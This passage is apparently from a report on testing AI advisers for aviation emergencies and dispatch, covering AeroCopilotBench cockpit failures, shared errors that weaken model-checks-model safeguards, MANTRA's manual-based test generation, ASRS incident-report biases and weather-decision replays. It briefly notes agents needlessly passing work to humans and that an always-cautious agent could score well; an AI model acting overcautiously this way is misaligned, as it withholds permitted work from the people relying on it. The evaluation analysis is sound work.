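| High voltage or alternator failure (Cessna) | Left the first avionics circuit on | Radios and navigation are essential | Switch it off; in cloud, keep the second circuit on |
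| Engine fire (Piper) | Closed the cowl flap, a vent for cooling air, on the burning engine | To starve the fire of air | Open it |
| Propeller overspeed (Piper) | Shut the engine down | The device that governs propeller speed has failed | Keep the engine running and reduce throttle, propeller speed and airspeed |

These reasons are hard to catch because they sound sensible, and a captain without the handbook open might well accept any of the five. Cutting off a fire's air, for example, is sound advice in a kitchen. In the overspeed case, deepseek-v4-pro shut down an engine turning at 2,710 revolutions per minute, ten above the limit, although the handbook's procedure also includes slowing the aircraft.

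Stronger models make far fewer slips but seem to keep many of the same wrong beliefs. From the weakest of the four models to the strongest, the number of missed goals and broken constraints with no stated reason fell from 526 to 114, while the number with a stated reason fell only from 164 to 117.

The five reasons concern four types of emergency, which account for 20 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had a success rate of 0.40 on these tasks, compared with 0.80 on 20 others that were equally hard for the four weakest models. Across all 12 models, a model whose overall success rate was ten points higher did about four points better on the affected tasks and about 14 points better on the comparison tasks.

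Yuan and colleagues read the reasons given by four models, but GPT-5.6-sol was not one of them. Its low score on the affected tasks is consistent with it sharing those models' beliefs, but doesn't prove that it does. The researchers also selected these tasks because models had failed them, and half involve the electrical fire, which has a long checklist, so some of the gap in scores may reflect harder procedures.

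Even so, the finding weakens the obvious safeguard of having a second model check the first, as the air-taxi planner FRAMe does. Suppose an adviser gives a wrong answer 10 times in every 100 that the crew consults it. If a checker catches nine in ten errors, one wrong answer reaches the captain. But if five of the ten errors rest on a mistaken assumption that the checker shares, and it catches only one in ten of those, then 4.5 of the shared errors and 0.5 of the others get through. The captain then receives five wrong answers in every 100, five times as many as the developer expected.

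The overlap was strong in the Piper engine fire, where Qwen3.7-max wrongly closed the cowl flap to starve the fire in 11 of its 12 runs, and Kimi-K2.6 did so in 10 of 12. If a developer paired the two models' runs at random and accepted any setting on which both agreed, the wrong setting would pass about three times in four. Yuan and colleagues didn't have one model review another's work. That would be worth testing, because a model might notice a mistake as a reviewer that it would make as an operator.

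Using models from different suppliers is therefore not enough to make a check independent. It may still help, as gemini-3.5-flash's better record on the Piper engine fires suggests. But a developer who relies on it in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, should run both models on the same tasks and count how often they make the same mistake. A checker that works from different information would probably be better, such as one that compares each proposed setting with the handbook's text or with rules a person has written from it.

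### What changes when the agent has the manual

AeroCopilotBench withholds the handbook's emergency procedures and instructs the models to recall them from their own aviation knowledge. Pilots have to memorise only the immediate actions, which the Cessna handbook prints in bold type, and can read the rest from the checklist. The 72.6% result therefore measures recall and execution together, and does not estimate how a retrieval-based adviser would perform.

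Supplying the handbook would probably correct the cowl-flap error, since the handbook states the right setting. It's less clear that having the handbook would stop a model from skipping a step it has already learned or dismissing a warning it has just read. Someone could settle much of this by rerunning the same tasks in Yuan and colleagues' simulator with the handbook and comparing the failures.

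Most studies that give a model documents do not have it operate any cockpit controls. In *Virtual Co-Pilot*, an earlier study aimed at single-pilot flying, a model that received the pilot's instruction and the instrument readings analysed the situation correctly in 90.5% of cases and retrieved the right procedure information in 86.5%. *AviationLLM* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combined retrieval with extra training on which of two answers is better, and improved a model's accuracy on theory questions for aviation trainees. AviationCopilot (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is modelled on the training of human pilots, but Yuan and colleagues class its test set, OpenAviation, with the question-and-answer benchmarks that have no working cockpit.

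The Stanford copilot from the Learjet trial also leaves operating the switches to the crew. Stanford Report (2026) compares it to a very advanced "Ctrl + F", the keyboard shortcut for finding a word in a document.

AeroCopilotBench has other limits as a test for airline use. Both aircraft are light and have simple systems, whereas an airliner has longer procedures and a display that presents many of them to the crew. The handbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and a model could do worse on an airline's private manual. The instructions also forbade the models to ask the captain anything, so the benchmark gives no evidence about escalation, which means handing a decision to a person when the agent can't or shouldn't make it. A question such as "Can you still smell smoke?" might have prevented the failure in the electrical fire run.

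### Generating tests from a manual

Writing 73 tasks and tracing every constraint to a clause takes a lot of expert time, and an airline's manuals are much longer than a light aircraft's handbook. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, automated most of the work. Their program reads a manual and a list of the agent's tools, and produces tasks along with checks that a computer can apply to the record of the agent's actions. For the Cessna's electrical fire, it would work roughly like this:

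1. The program splits the manual into sections, and a language model marks which ones refer to each other. The program picks a few sections, and the model writes a situation based on them, with all the necessary facts.
2. The model writes the checks. They can require an action, forbid one, or fix the order of two. Here they might require the agent to use the extinguisher and later open the vents.
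3. Working separately from the same text, the model writes a formal description of the procedure. For each action, the description states what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. The vents, for example, may open only if the fire is out.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical formulas, compares the two.
5. Where they disagree, the model repairs one or the other. After five rounds, any case that is still unresolved goes to a person.

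Step 4 compares the checks with the formal description in both directions. The solver first looks for a sequence of actions that passes the checks but that the description doesn't allow. For example, if the checks required the agent to use the extinguisher and open the vents but didn't specify the order, the solver could return "open the vents, then use the extinguisher", and the repair would add the missing order. The solver then looks for a sequence that the description allows but that fails exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict. To keep the search manageable, Anand and colleagues considered sequences of at most 16 actions, so the solver would miss a conflict that appears only in a longer procedure.

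The 285 tasks were selected from about 700 generated situations and are based on six manuals. One manual is a Flight Safety Foundation cabin-safety guide of nearly 17,000 words, with 148 tools for actions such as reporting hazards and stowing bags. Cabin crew do these jobs, not pilots, but the agents did have the manual available.

The agents still omitted required actions when they had the manual. Anand and colleagues tested six models, mostly small ones, and recorded 10,895 failed checks over all the manuals. In 58% of these, the agent never performed a required action, and in another 18% it skipped an action on which an ordering check depended. In only 2% did it perform the right actions in the wrong order. Typically, the agent changed something before looking up information the manual told it to look up first. Larger models would probably do better, but these omissions resemble those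 in the simulated cockpit closely enough to suggest that supplying the manual won't remove them.

MANTRA also has a shared-error problem, because the same model, GPT-5.4, wrote both the checks and the formal description. If the model made the same error about a passage in both, the solver would find no conflict. Anand and colleagues inspected every automatically accepted task and found no such case. This is encouraging, but spotting a subtle error requires knowing the procedure.

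The selection of tasks is a bigger concern for aviation. The disagreements that remained after the repairs came mainly from ambiguous passages in the manual, and Anand and colleagues dropped those cases from the benchmark instead of sending them to a reviewer. The remaining tasks are therefore weighted towards passages with one clear reading, while an agent is most likely to need testing on the unclear ones. An airline could use the method to regenerate routine tests whenever a manual changes, and have its training captains review the cases that the program couldn't resolve. Some of those cases would show that the manual needs rewriting.

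### When the manual does not fit the emergency

Both benchmarks score agreement with a manual, which makes sense only when the manual fits the situation. Two simultaneous failures may call for conflicting checklists, a switch may be stuck, or a procedure may require more height or time than the crew has. The captain may then lawfully depart from the manual, but a test that treats every departure as an error would mark a justified one wrong, just like the cowl-flap mistake.

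The international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA) argues in *AI in Civil Aviation* that people can use experience and their senses to react to unpredictable situations, and that they remain better at knowing "what to look for". This is the position of a body that represents pilots, not a measurement. AeroCopilotBench can't confirm or refute it, because all its tasks have a solution in the handbook.

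Testers could build cases in which the agent completes every step of the Cessna's fire procedure, including the standby battery step, and the warning stays lit. Either the fire is still burning or the warning is faulty, and the crew can't tell which from the panel alone. The handbook allows the crew to restore power only once the fire is out. A good agent would therefore leave the power off, tell the captain that the steps are complete but the warning persists, and ask about smoke. Inventing another step, or deciding that the warning was latched and carrying on, would be a poor response. The test would need a simulated captain that can answer questions.

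The scoring would also have to penalise needless questions. In MANTRA's three customer-service manuals, agents' most common forbidden action was passing the customer to a human when they should have handled the request themselves under the rules. In a cockpit emergency, an agent that refers every step to the captain adds to the captain's workload when it is already high.

Each of these cases should therefore be paired with a version in which the handbook does fit. In that version of the fire case, the warning stops after the last step, and the agent should carry on and restore power without asking. An agent that departs from the handbook in both versions is probably following its own general beliefs, and one that departs in neither isn't noticing the mismatch. An agent shows the judgement the captain would rely on only if it treats the two versions differently and can name the fact that made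 the difference.

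## Learning from incident reports: the US Aviation Safety Reporting System

Testers can find emergencies that a handbook's writers didn't foresee by reading reports from crews who ran into them. The largest collection of voluntary reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA, the US space agency, has run since 1976. ASRS is a good source of test cases but a poor guide to the best decision, even though its reports describe what crews decided and what happened next.

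### Who reports, and what protection they get

NASA describes the system's origin in *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on approach to Washington Dulles and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and misread the approach chart. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

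Pilots, controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew and mechanics can now report anything they consider unsafe. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 reports for 2023. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, including 107,100 that airlines would forward from their own reporting programmes.

The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it, because people would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that punishes them. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot filed the report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

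Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and choose which to analyse fully. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of reports reach the public database. An analyst codes these reports for details such as the weather, the phase of flight and the result, and may phone the reporter to clarify a point. According to NASA's *Search Strategies*, the finished record contains the codes, the reporter's narrative, and a synopsis of one or two sentences by the analyst.

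### What the reports can and cannot establish

NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports, so they can contain errors. For example, the FAA says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. The FAA advises that ASRS reports can be very effective for identifying hazards and the precursors of accidents, but that analysts should generally not use them to determine distributions or trends. NASA likewise says that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, "although they are sometimes treated as such".

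The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to report. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how a new safety programme led US air traffic controllers to file far more reports. Someone looking only at the count might have concluded that air traffic control had become more dangerous.

Accident investigations cover far fewer events, but investigators can check a crew's account against recorders, wreckage and other witnesses. ASRS excludes accidents, which are reported to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Airlines can collect recorded flight data from uneventful flights too, but the data show only what the aircraft did, while an incident report also gives the crew's own explanation. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) points out a similar limitation in earlier machine-learning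 studies, which could classify hard landings but rarely explained them.

### Language models as readers of reports

Yiu and colleagues reviewed 175 studies, 54 of which covered accidents and incidents. The earliest of these to use a large language model, in 2022, presented a question-answering system. Researchers have since used these models to extract decisions from reports and invent new incidents.

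Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of emergency decision-making patterns in civil aviation risk events*, used a language model to extract what crews observed, decided and did from 300 ASRS reports of fires. They identified six decision-making patterns, and how often crews used each one was strongly associated with the severity of the outcome. Crews generally explored the problem before settling on a course, and this narrowing was more pronounced in severe events. A fierce fire leaves a crew with fewer options, so the severity may have produced the narrowing rather than the reverse. The abstract gives neither an error rate for the extraction nor a comparison with human coders.

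Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, had language models write new incidents. They started from 9,964 ASRS reports and set aside 1,993 for evaluation. The user names an outcome, such as a diversion, and the model returns a set of coded factors and a matching narrative. They tried three small models in several configurations, with 200 attempts each. In the configuration they chose, they gave a Llama model three real reports as examples, and 13% of its scenarios were invalid because they broke the format, used a code that doesn't exist or had the wrong outcome. Without examples, 4% of the same model's scenarios were invalid, but they looked less like real incidents. Further training on 1,000 reports raised the failure rate without examples from 4% to 97%.

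To measure realism, Mascia and colleagues compared each scenario with the most similar report they had set aside. In the chosen configuration, the two shared on average about 46% of the factors that appeared in either. No human coders judged the scenarios, so the 13% error rate covers only their format, not whether they make sense. In the paper's example of an ASRS record, the codes describe a failed flight control computer during the climb, but the narrative is about a slat warning on the approach. The researchers probably mixed up two events, which a format check wouldn't catch.

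In *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) used accident records instead of incident reports. They turned 68,681 NTSB records into a knowledge graph, a database of things (accidents, aircraft, airlines) and the named links between them. A language model translates the user's question into a database query, and the system words its answer from the records it finds. Iyengar and colleagues claim better accuracy than a language model alone, but they publish no error rates and no comparison with human analysts. In their example, a user asks for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles. The query filtered for both conditions and found two records, but the results had a blank for the location and left out the manufacturer, so the system replied that it couldn't answer. That was better than inventing an answer, but the two records may well have been the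 right ones.

These studies don't establish how accurately a model codes a report. Testers could measure this with fairly little work, because NASA's analysts have already coded the public records. The model would code the narratives without seeing the analysts' codes, and testers would compare the two sets. A second analyst should code the same sample to show how often two experts agree. Testers should also set aside any report where an analyst phoned the person who filed it, since those codes may depend on facts that aren't in the narrative.

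### Why the reports cannot show which decision was best

The larger problem is what the reports leave out, and accurate coding would not solve it. Suppose storms are building near the destination of 2,000 flights. Half the crews continue, and 2% of those flights end badly. The other half divert, and 1% of those flights end badly. Crews report half of the bad endings after either choice. They report only 1% of uneventful continuations, because a crew that lands as planned has little to write about, but 20% of uneventful diversions, because they have to explain those to the company anyway.

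| | Continue | Divert |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad endings | 20 | 10 |
| Uneventful flights | 980 | 990 |
| Reports of bad endings | 10 | 5 |
| Reports of uneventful flights | about 10 | 198 |
| Bad endings as a share of all flights | 2% | 1% |
| Bad endings as a share of reports | about 50% | about 2.5% |

Continuing is twice as risky as diverting, but in the reports it looks about twenty times as risky. The distortion follows a simple formula:

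odds of a bad ending in the reports = true odds × (share of bad endings reported ÷ share of uneventful flights reported)

The multiplier is 50 ÷ 1 = 50 for continuing and 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 for diverting. Collecting more reports would not change either number, but it would make the same wrong answer look more certain.

Here the safer choice also looks safer in the reports, but only by chance. If crews reported 20% of uneventful continuations and 1% of uneventful diversions, bad endings would make up about 5% of the reports on continuing and 34% of those on diverting. Diverting would look seven times as risky as continuing, when it is actually half as risky. An agent trained on these reports to pick the choice that usually works out would learn to continue.

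Anyone who knew the reporting rates could reverse the calculation. An airline can count its diversions, but usually not the crews who considered diverting and then continued. NASA once tried to avoid relying on voluntary reports by surveying pilots by telephone, but a National Academies committee found that the sample was biased and that a substantial fraction of the answers were implausibly large.

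The exclusion of accidents distorts the data further. A choice that nearly always ends in either a smooth flight or a crash would rarely appear in ASRS, because few crews report smooth flights and NASA leaves out crashes.

The narratives are also subject to hindsight bias, because reporters know how the flight ended when they write them. A captain who found a way between two storm cells may write that the gap was wide and the radar picture clear. If the aircraft had hit severe turbulence there, the captain might have remembered the gap as narrow and the radar picture as doubtful. The bias therefore affects the facts that an agent would need to learn from. Reporters may also have a reason to play down their mistakes, although the FAA believes this is becoming less common.

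Even a complete and accurate record would show only what happened under the option each crew took, not what would have happened to the same flight under the other. The crews who diverted may owe part of their better record to having more fuel, or they may have faced the worst storms, in which case diverting is even safer than the figures suggest. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that participants at a forum of about 240 aviation professionals raised a related concern, that AI tools for safety analysis may present correlations without enough causal or operational context.

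Estimating how often a choice goes wrong therefore requires data that include uneventful flights, such as the recorded traffic used in collision-avoidance simulations or replays of past weather.

### What the reports are good for

None of this matters much if the aim is to find out what can go wrong. One credible report can show that a hazard exists, however many similar events went unreported. United's pilots had found the hazard at Dulles six weeks before the TWA accident, and that was enough to justify a warning, even without knowing how often crews encountered it.

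NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023. One of them concerned a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern. An agent that retrieved the pilots' chart would quote it correctly and still advise a turn that the controller didn't expect. A designer who assumed that official documents are consistent would probably never test for this error.

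Reports also contain combinations of weather, faults and misunderstandings that a designer working through one failure at a time would miss. Mascia and colleagues built a second version of their generator to look for more of these. A search program proposes a set of factors for a given outcome and scores the set by precedent. It calculates the share of single factors, of pairs and of any larger combinations in the set that have occurred at least once with that outcome, then adds the shares. Suppose the outcome is a diversion and the factors are icing, darkness and a failed display. If each factor has occurred with a diversion, two of the three pairs have, and all three together never have, the score is 1 + 2/3 + 0, or about 1.67 out of a possible 3.

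The score considers only whether a combination occurred, not how often, which suits ASRS because its frequencies mean little. The program also rejects sets that are too close to a past event, so its output combines familiar factors in new ways. The language model then writes a narrative around those factors. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that an expert still has to decide whether the narrative makes sense.

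### Turning a report into a test

The specimen record includes a slat narrative short enough to show how a report becomes a test. The crew was approaching at 7,000 feet when a message warned of a disagreement in the leading-edge slats. They declared an emergency, asked for fire trucks, ran the checklist, briefed the cabin crew and landed. According to the end of the narrative, the maintenance log had two earlier entries for the same fault.

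1. **Cut the narrative at the decision point.** The case should stop when the message appears. Everything after that is the crew's answer, and the agent shouldn't see it.
2. **Remove hindsight.** The synopsis has to go, along with the codes for the result, the contributing factors and the main problem, because an analyst wrote all of these knowing the ending. The log entries are harder. If the crew had read the log before departure, the agent should have it too. If they learned of the entries after landing, it should not. The narrative doesn't make this clear, so testers could write a version for each.
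3. **Fill the gaps.** The narrative gives no fuel, wind or runway length, and NASA has removed the details that would let a tester look them up. An expert has to supply realistic values and label them as invented. They may decide the answer, as the fuel and the tailwind did for the diversion adviser.
4. **Have experts judge the options blind.** Each expert works alone, without knowing what the crew did, how the flight ended or what the agent advised. The expert marks each option as acceptable or not and notes what the captain needs to know.
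5. **Add cases in which nothing is wrong.** Somebody was worried enough to write every report in the database, so an agent that always advised the most cautious option could score well. Testers should mix in similar flights on which continuing as planned is the right decision.

Blind judging matters because experts are also prone to hindsight bias. A captain who knows that the aircraft ran off the runway will probably find the decision to land less acceptable than one who doesn't. Testers could measure this bias by telling half the experts the outcome and comparing the two groups' verdicts.

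Testers need to hide some of the finished cases from the developers, and they should choose whole families of related cases rather than individual cases at random. A family is a set of events with the same underlying problem, such as one confusing chart or one recurring fault. NASA combines reports of the same event, but when different crews run into the same problem on different days, their reports remain separate. Suppose 1,000 cases consist of 200 families of five. If testers hide a random fifth of the cases, the chance that all four relatives of a hidden case are also hidden is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the developers will have worked with a close relative of nearly every hidden case. If testers hide 40 whole families instead, the developers will have seen no relatives of the hidden cases.

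A report's date matters too, because the model may have seen the database in training, just as it may have seen Pre-Flight's public questions, and the reports include how each incident ended. The safest hidden cases come from reports that NASA published after the model's training data ended. The slat narrative would not qualify, since it is full of abbreviations that NASA used until August 2009, but it could still serve as a practice case. Testers can also use later reports to check whether the agent copes with new equipment and procedures. If a recent report belongs to an old family of incidents, testers should score it separately, because the agent may recognise the trap without having read that report.

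### When the experts disagree

Suppose five captains judge the diversion adviser's jammed-slats case. All five reject Alder, where the runway is too short. Three choose Birch, which is legal but has little runway to spare, and two choose Cedar, which has a long runway but breaks the fuel rule. An answer key based on the majority would mark Cedar wrong, although two qualified captains would have gone there.

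Before scoring anything, testers should find out why the captains disagree. If one expected the wind at Birch to strengthen and another didn't, testers can add a forecast and ask again. If they read the fuel rule differently, the airline's flight operations department should say which reading applies. If they agree on the facts and the rules and still choose differently, both answers should count as acceptable. The agent would then fail if it chose Alder, and pass if it chose Birch or Cedar and told the captain about the thin runway margin at Birch and the fuel shortfall at Cedar.

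The captains should judge alone first, then see one another's reasons. One of them may have noticed something the others missed, such as a closed taxiway that would leave the aircraft stuck on the only runway. Testers can check a fact like that, and if it's true, it should outweigh four votes. They should also keep the original verdicts, since a senior captain may have persuaded the others without giving a good reason.

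It is better to report the disputed cases separately than to drop them the way Anand and colleagues dropped ambiguous passages. On the agreed cases, the agent's share of acceptable answers is a meaningful score. On the disputed ones, testers should mainly check whether the agent tells the captain that the choice is close and what it depends on. For example, an agent that recommends Birch with complete confidence has missed something that two of the five captains saw.

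## Deciding on weather: replaying past flights and running beside dispatchers

Incident reports leave out most flights on which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often a weather decision turns out well. Airline records include those flights, and weather services keep old forecasts. Testers can combine the two to test an agent on past decisions, and can later run it on live flights without anyone acting on its advice.

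### What a dispatcher knows about the weather

A dispatcher works mainly from four kinds of weather data:

- **Observations** give the current wind, visibility, cloud and temperature at an airport. Most airports issue one an hour, plus an extra one if conditions change sharply.
- **Airport forecasts** give the expected conditions at one airport, usually for the next 24 or 30 hours.
- **Hazard warnings** cover thunderstorms, icing, turbulence and volcanic ash over a wide area.
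- **Winds aloft** are forecasts of wind and temperature at different heights. The planning software needs them to calculate flight time and fuel.

Much weather information arrives in code. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an observation from Half Moon Bay, California, that includes "27005KT 9SM BKN060". This means wind from 270 degrees (due west) at 5 knots, visibility of 9 miles, and a broken cloud layer at 6,000 feet. An ordinary program can decode these groups reliably, so there is little reason to use a language model.

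The age of weather data is a harder problem. An observation from 16:55 can't include fog that formed at 17:10. In AviationPros' *Turning Data Into Decisions* (2026), Curt Castagna, who heads the US National Air Transportation Association, points out that a cockpit app may get its weather from the internet, a radio link or a satellite, and that these sources don't always carry the same products or update equally often. He wants AI tools to show the time of each item and signal when data are missing, delayed or in conflict.

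The data can also be wrong at the source. A user of the flight-planning app SkyDemon complained to CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme. SkyDemon's support team had acknowledged an error in its forecast provider's feed and applied a fix, but had not explained how it would detect future errors. An agent reading such a feed could give bad advice even if its model worked perfectly.

Forecasts are uncertain even when every feed works, and an airport forecast includes only part of that uncertainty. By international convention, it normally leaves out any change the forecaster considers less than 30% likely. A dispatcher or agent that needs to account for a 20% chance of closure has to get that estimate from another source.

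### How language models have done so far

In *Chain-of-Thought Flight Planner*, Tabrizian, Ghazanfari and Wei (2025) had a language model plan air-taxi routes around hazardous winds. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Darrell and colleagues describe the share of valid plans as high, and Tabrizian and colleagues report that a customised prompt without worked examples gave the best results.

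FRAMe, the later planner from the same group, has more detailed results, although its no-fly zones are fixed shapes rather than weather. A plan counts as valid if it stays in the permitted airspace, joins the right origin and destination, and crosses no zone. The researchers compared the models' valid plans with routes from A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. The A* routes averaged 190 km and passed within 1.9 km of a zone. The language models' routes were a few kilometres longer but stayed between 3.6 and 5.3 km away, on average. Because storms move, that extra clearance would be useful near one.

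The zones in these tests did not move, however, so planning around them required no forecast. FRAMe's memory also retrieves only earlier plans with exactly the same zones, origin and destination. Storms don't repeat that exactly, so the memory would need another way to find similar cases.

Darrell and colleagues tested whether models could recognise danger at an airport without a control tower, where pilots announce their positions to one another by radio. They built 100 artificial scenarios for Half Moon Bay, each with a radio transcript and a weather observation. People with experience flying light aircraft reviewed every label. They used six as examples for the models and tested on the other 94.

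| Model | Missed, of 63 dangerous cases | False alarms, of 31 safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 0 |

The table shows each model's best result from six ways of prompting. The researchers chose the best prompt using the same 94 cases on which they report results, so the table probably overstates every model's accuracy. For some models, accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral-7B was right 90% of the time when it reasoned step by step without examples, but only 36% of the time when it also received six examples.

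Two-thirds of the test cases were dangerous, far more than in real traffic. If 1 situation in 100 were dangerous, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates would produce about 97 correct alerts and 640 false ones in 10,000 situations, and people would probably start to ignore the alerts. Darrell and colleagues caution that their figures come from a controlled benchmark at a single airport and are not an estimate of performance in use.

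The models in this test also judged a situation that had already developed, mostly from what the pilots said. A dispatcher has to act on weather that might not arrive, and neither FRAMe nor the Half Moon Bay benchmark tests that.

### A 20% chance of closure

In another invented case, an airliner is an hour from its destination, and there is a 20% chance that a thunderstorm will have closed the airport by then. Diverting now, to a large airport where the airline has staff, costs $15,000. If the flight continues and the airport is closed, the aircraft has to divert to a small airport nearby. The crew runs out of duty time, the passengers stay overnight and the airline cancels flights the next morning, which costs $60,000 in total. If the airport stays open, continuing costs nothing extra. In every case, the aircraft would land with at least the legally required fuel.

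The expected cost of continuing is 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000, which is less than $15,000, so the flight should continue. If *p* is the chance of closure, the two choices cost the same when *p* × $60,000 = $15,000, or *p* = 25%. Above 25%, diverting is better. More generally:

break-even probability = cost of diverting early ÷ cost of arriving to a closed airport

If arriving at a closed airport cost $100,000, the break-even probability would be 15%, and the same 20% forecast would justify a diversion. Two dispatchers who read the forecast the same way can therefore disagree if they expect different costs. An agent should display both the probability and the costs behind its advice.

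The example also shows why testers can't mark such a decision by its outcome. The table compares two sets of 100 evenings.

| | 20% chance of closure | 40% chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings when continuing works | 80 | 60 |
| Total cost of always continuing | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Total cost of always diverting | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Better choice | Continue | Divert |

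When the chance of closure is 20%, an examiner who looked only at the outcome would mark the correct decision to continue as wrong on 20 evenings out of 100. At 40%, continuing is a mistake, but the examiner would mark it right on 60 evenings out of 100. An agent that learned from those marks would continue whenever the chance of closure was below 50%, and over the 100 evenings at 40% it would cost the airline $900,000 more than diverting.

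Outcomes are still useful for checking the probabilities. If an agent gives a 20% chance of closure on many evenings, the airport should close on about a fifth of them. This check needs a large sample, though. With 100 evenings, the standard error is four percentage points, so testers could hardly tell a true rate of 20% from one of 25%, the rate at which the best choice changes. With 1,600 independent evenings, it falls to one point.

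A good dispatcher might also see an option that the calculation leaves out. Suppose the crew could hold for twenty minutes near the large airport, at a cost of $2,000, and by then would know whether the storm was going to hit the destination. They would divert only if it was, so the expected cost would be $2,000 + 0.2 × $15,000 = $5,000. That is much cheaper than either of the other choices, provided that the aircraft has the fuel. Testers should therefore let the agent propose the options instead of giving it two to choose from.

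The dispatcher can choose by cost here only because every option is safe and legal. If continuing might leave the aircraft short of fuel, the dispatcher shouldn't put a price on that risk and add it to the hotel bills. The agent should apply the safety limits first, then compare the costs of the remaining options.

### Replaying past flights

In a historical replay, testers give the agent a real past decision and only the information available at the time. Suppose the flight was due at 18:00 and the dispatcher and captain had to decide at 17:00.

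1. **Choose the flights.** Testers should sample from the whole schedule, including quiet days. They can take extra flights from stormy days as long as they record how many, so that they can weight the results afterwards.
2. **Freeze the information.** The agent may use only what had reached the dispatcher by 17:00. That excludes a forecast amended at 17:20, and also an observation taken at 16:55 that arrived at 17:04. Weather archives don't necessarily record when each message reached a particular airline, so testers may need the airline's own message logs.
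3. **Close the leaks.** Every tool the agent can call has to answer from the frozen data. Testers also remove the rest of the flight's track, its final delay and any later comments. As with incident reports, they should prefer flights from after the model's training data ended.
4. **Let the agent decide.** It gives its choice, its estimate of the risk and the facts that would change its advice. Testers repeat the run several times, because the answer may vary.
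5. **Compare the decision with the crew's choice and with an expert panel.** The experts judge blind, from the same frozen data.
6. **Record the path not flown as unobserved.** If the crew diverted and the agent would have continued, nobody knows how the flight would have gone.

The crew's choice is a useful comparison, but it should not be treated as the correct answer. The captain may have seen a gap in the clouds or heard another pilot describe the approach, and the dispatcher may have known that the small airport had no free parking stands. When the agent and the crew disagree, the experts should first ask whether the crew or dispatcher knew something missing from the record.

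If a crew diverted because of a storm, testers can still look up whether the original destination was closed at 18:00, because the crew's decision didn't affect the weather. Records won't show how long the aircraft would have waited in the queue, how much fuel it would have burned or whether its crew would have abandoned the approach. A simulator can estimate these, but testers should report the estimates separately from recorded facts. Using the result of another flight that did continue to fill the gaps is risky, because that flight may have had more fuel.

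A replay also has to end at the first important disagreement. If the agent would have diverted at 17:00 but the real flight continued, the position and fuel recorded at 17:30 don't reflect the agent's decision. Testers can start a new case from the real flight's position at 17:30, but they can't score the agent on the whole evening as if its decisions had been followed.

Replay covers only weather that has occurred, and an airline's archive may contain very few of the worst days. Aerospace America describes a project in which a language model writes practice scenarios for air traffic managers. Writing one by hand takes an estimated 15 to 20 hours. The researchers built statistical models from past weather and delays to keep the invented conditions realistic, and they didn't want managers to be able to tell an invented day from a real one. Testers could use similar scenarios to fill gaps in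 a replay, but an invented day can't show how often such weather occurs.

### Running beside the dispatchers

Shadow use means running the agent on live cases while its output has no effect on the operation. This exposes the agent to the late messages, outages and duplicate notices of a working day, which an archive may have lost. The dispatchers on duty shouldn't see the output, so that their decisions remain an independent comparison.

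The log should cover every demand, meaning every occasion on which the agent has to give a decision. For each one it should hold:

- every input with its time of arrival, including a note of any that failed to arrive;
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the manuals and the data feeds;
- the passages the agent retrieved and the tools it called;
- its advice, its estimate of the risk and the time it took;
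- the dispatcher's decision, with a brief reason;
- what the weather and the flight did afterwards.

Experts can't review all of this, but reading only the disagreements would miss cases where the agent and the dispatcher were both wrong. Suppose the agent and the dispatchers agree on 920 of 1,000 demands. A panel reviews all 80 disagreements and finds the agent's advice unacceptable in 22. If the review stopped there, the agent's error rate would appear to be 2.2%. But the panel also reviews 80 randomly chosen agreements and finds 2 in which both were wrong. That suggests about 23 shared errors among the 920, and a true error rate of about 4.5%. The estimate is rough, because 2 out of 80 is compatible with anything from about 3 to 80 shared errors. Reviewing more agreements would narrow that range.

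Evaluators also need to sample cases in which the agent gives no alert. In April, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026) added a "management-by-exception" dashboard to its airline dispatch software. Such dashboards generally direct dispatchers to the flights that need attention. If an agent chose those flights, its most serious errors could be on flights that nobody looked at.

A trial from May to September would include plenty of thunderstorms but no snow. To cover every season, shadow use should last at least a year. Even a full year produces limited evidence for each airport and season. If an airline has 500 flights a day and 2% of them involve a real choice about weather, the agent faces about 3,650 such choices in a year. Spread evenly over 20 airports and four seasons, that is about 46 for each combination, most of them probably mild cases.

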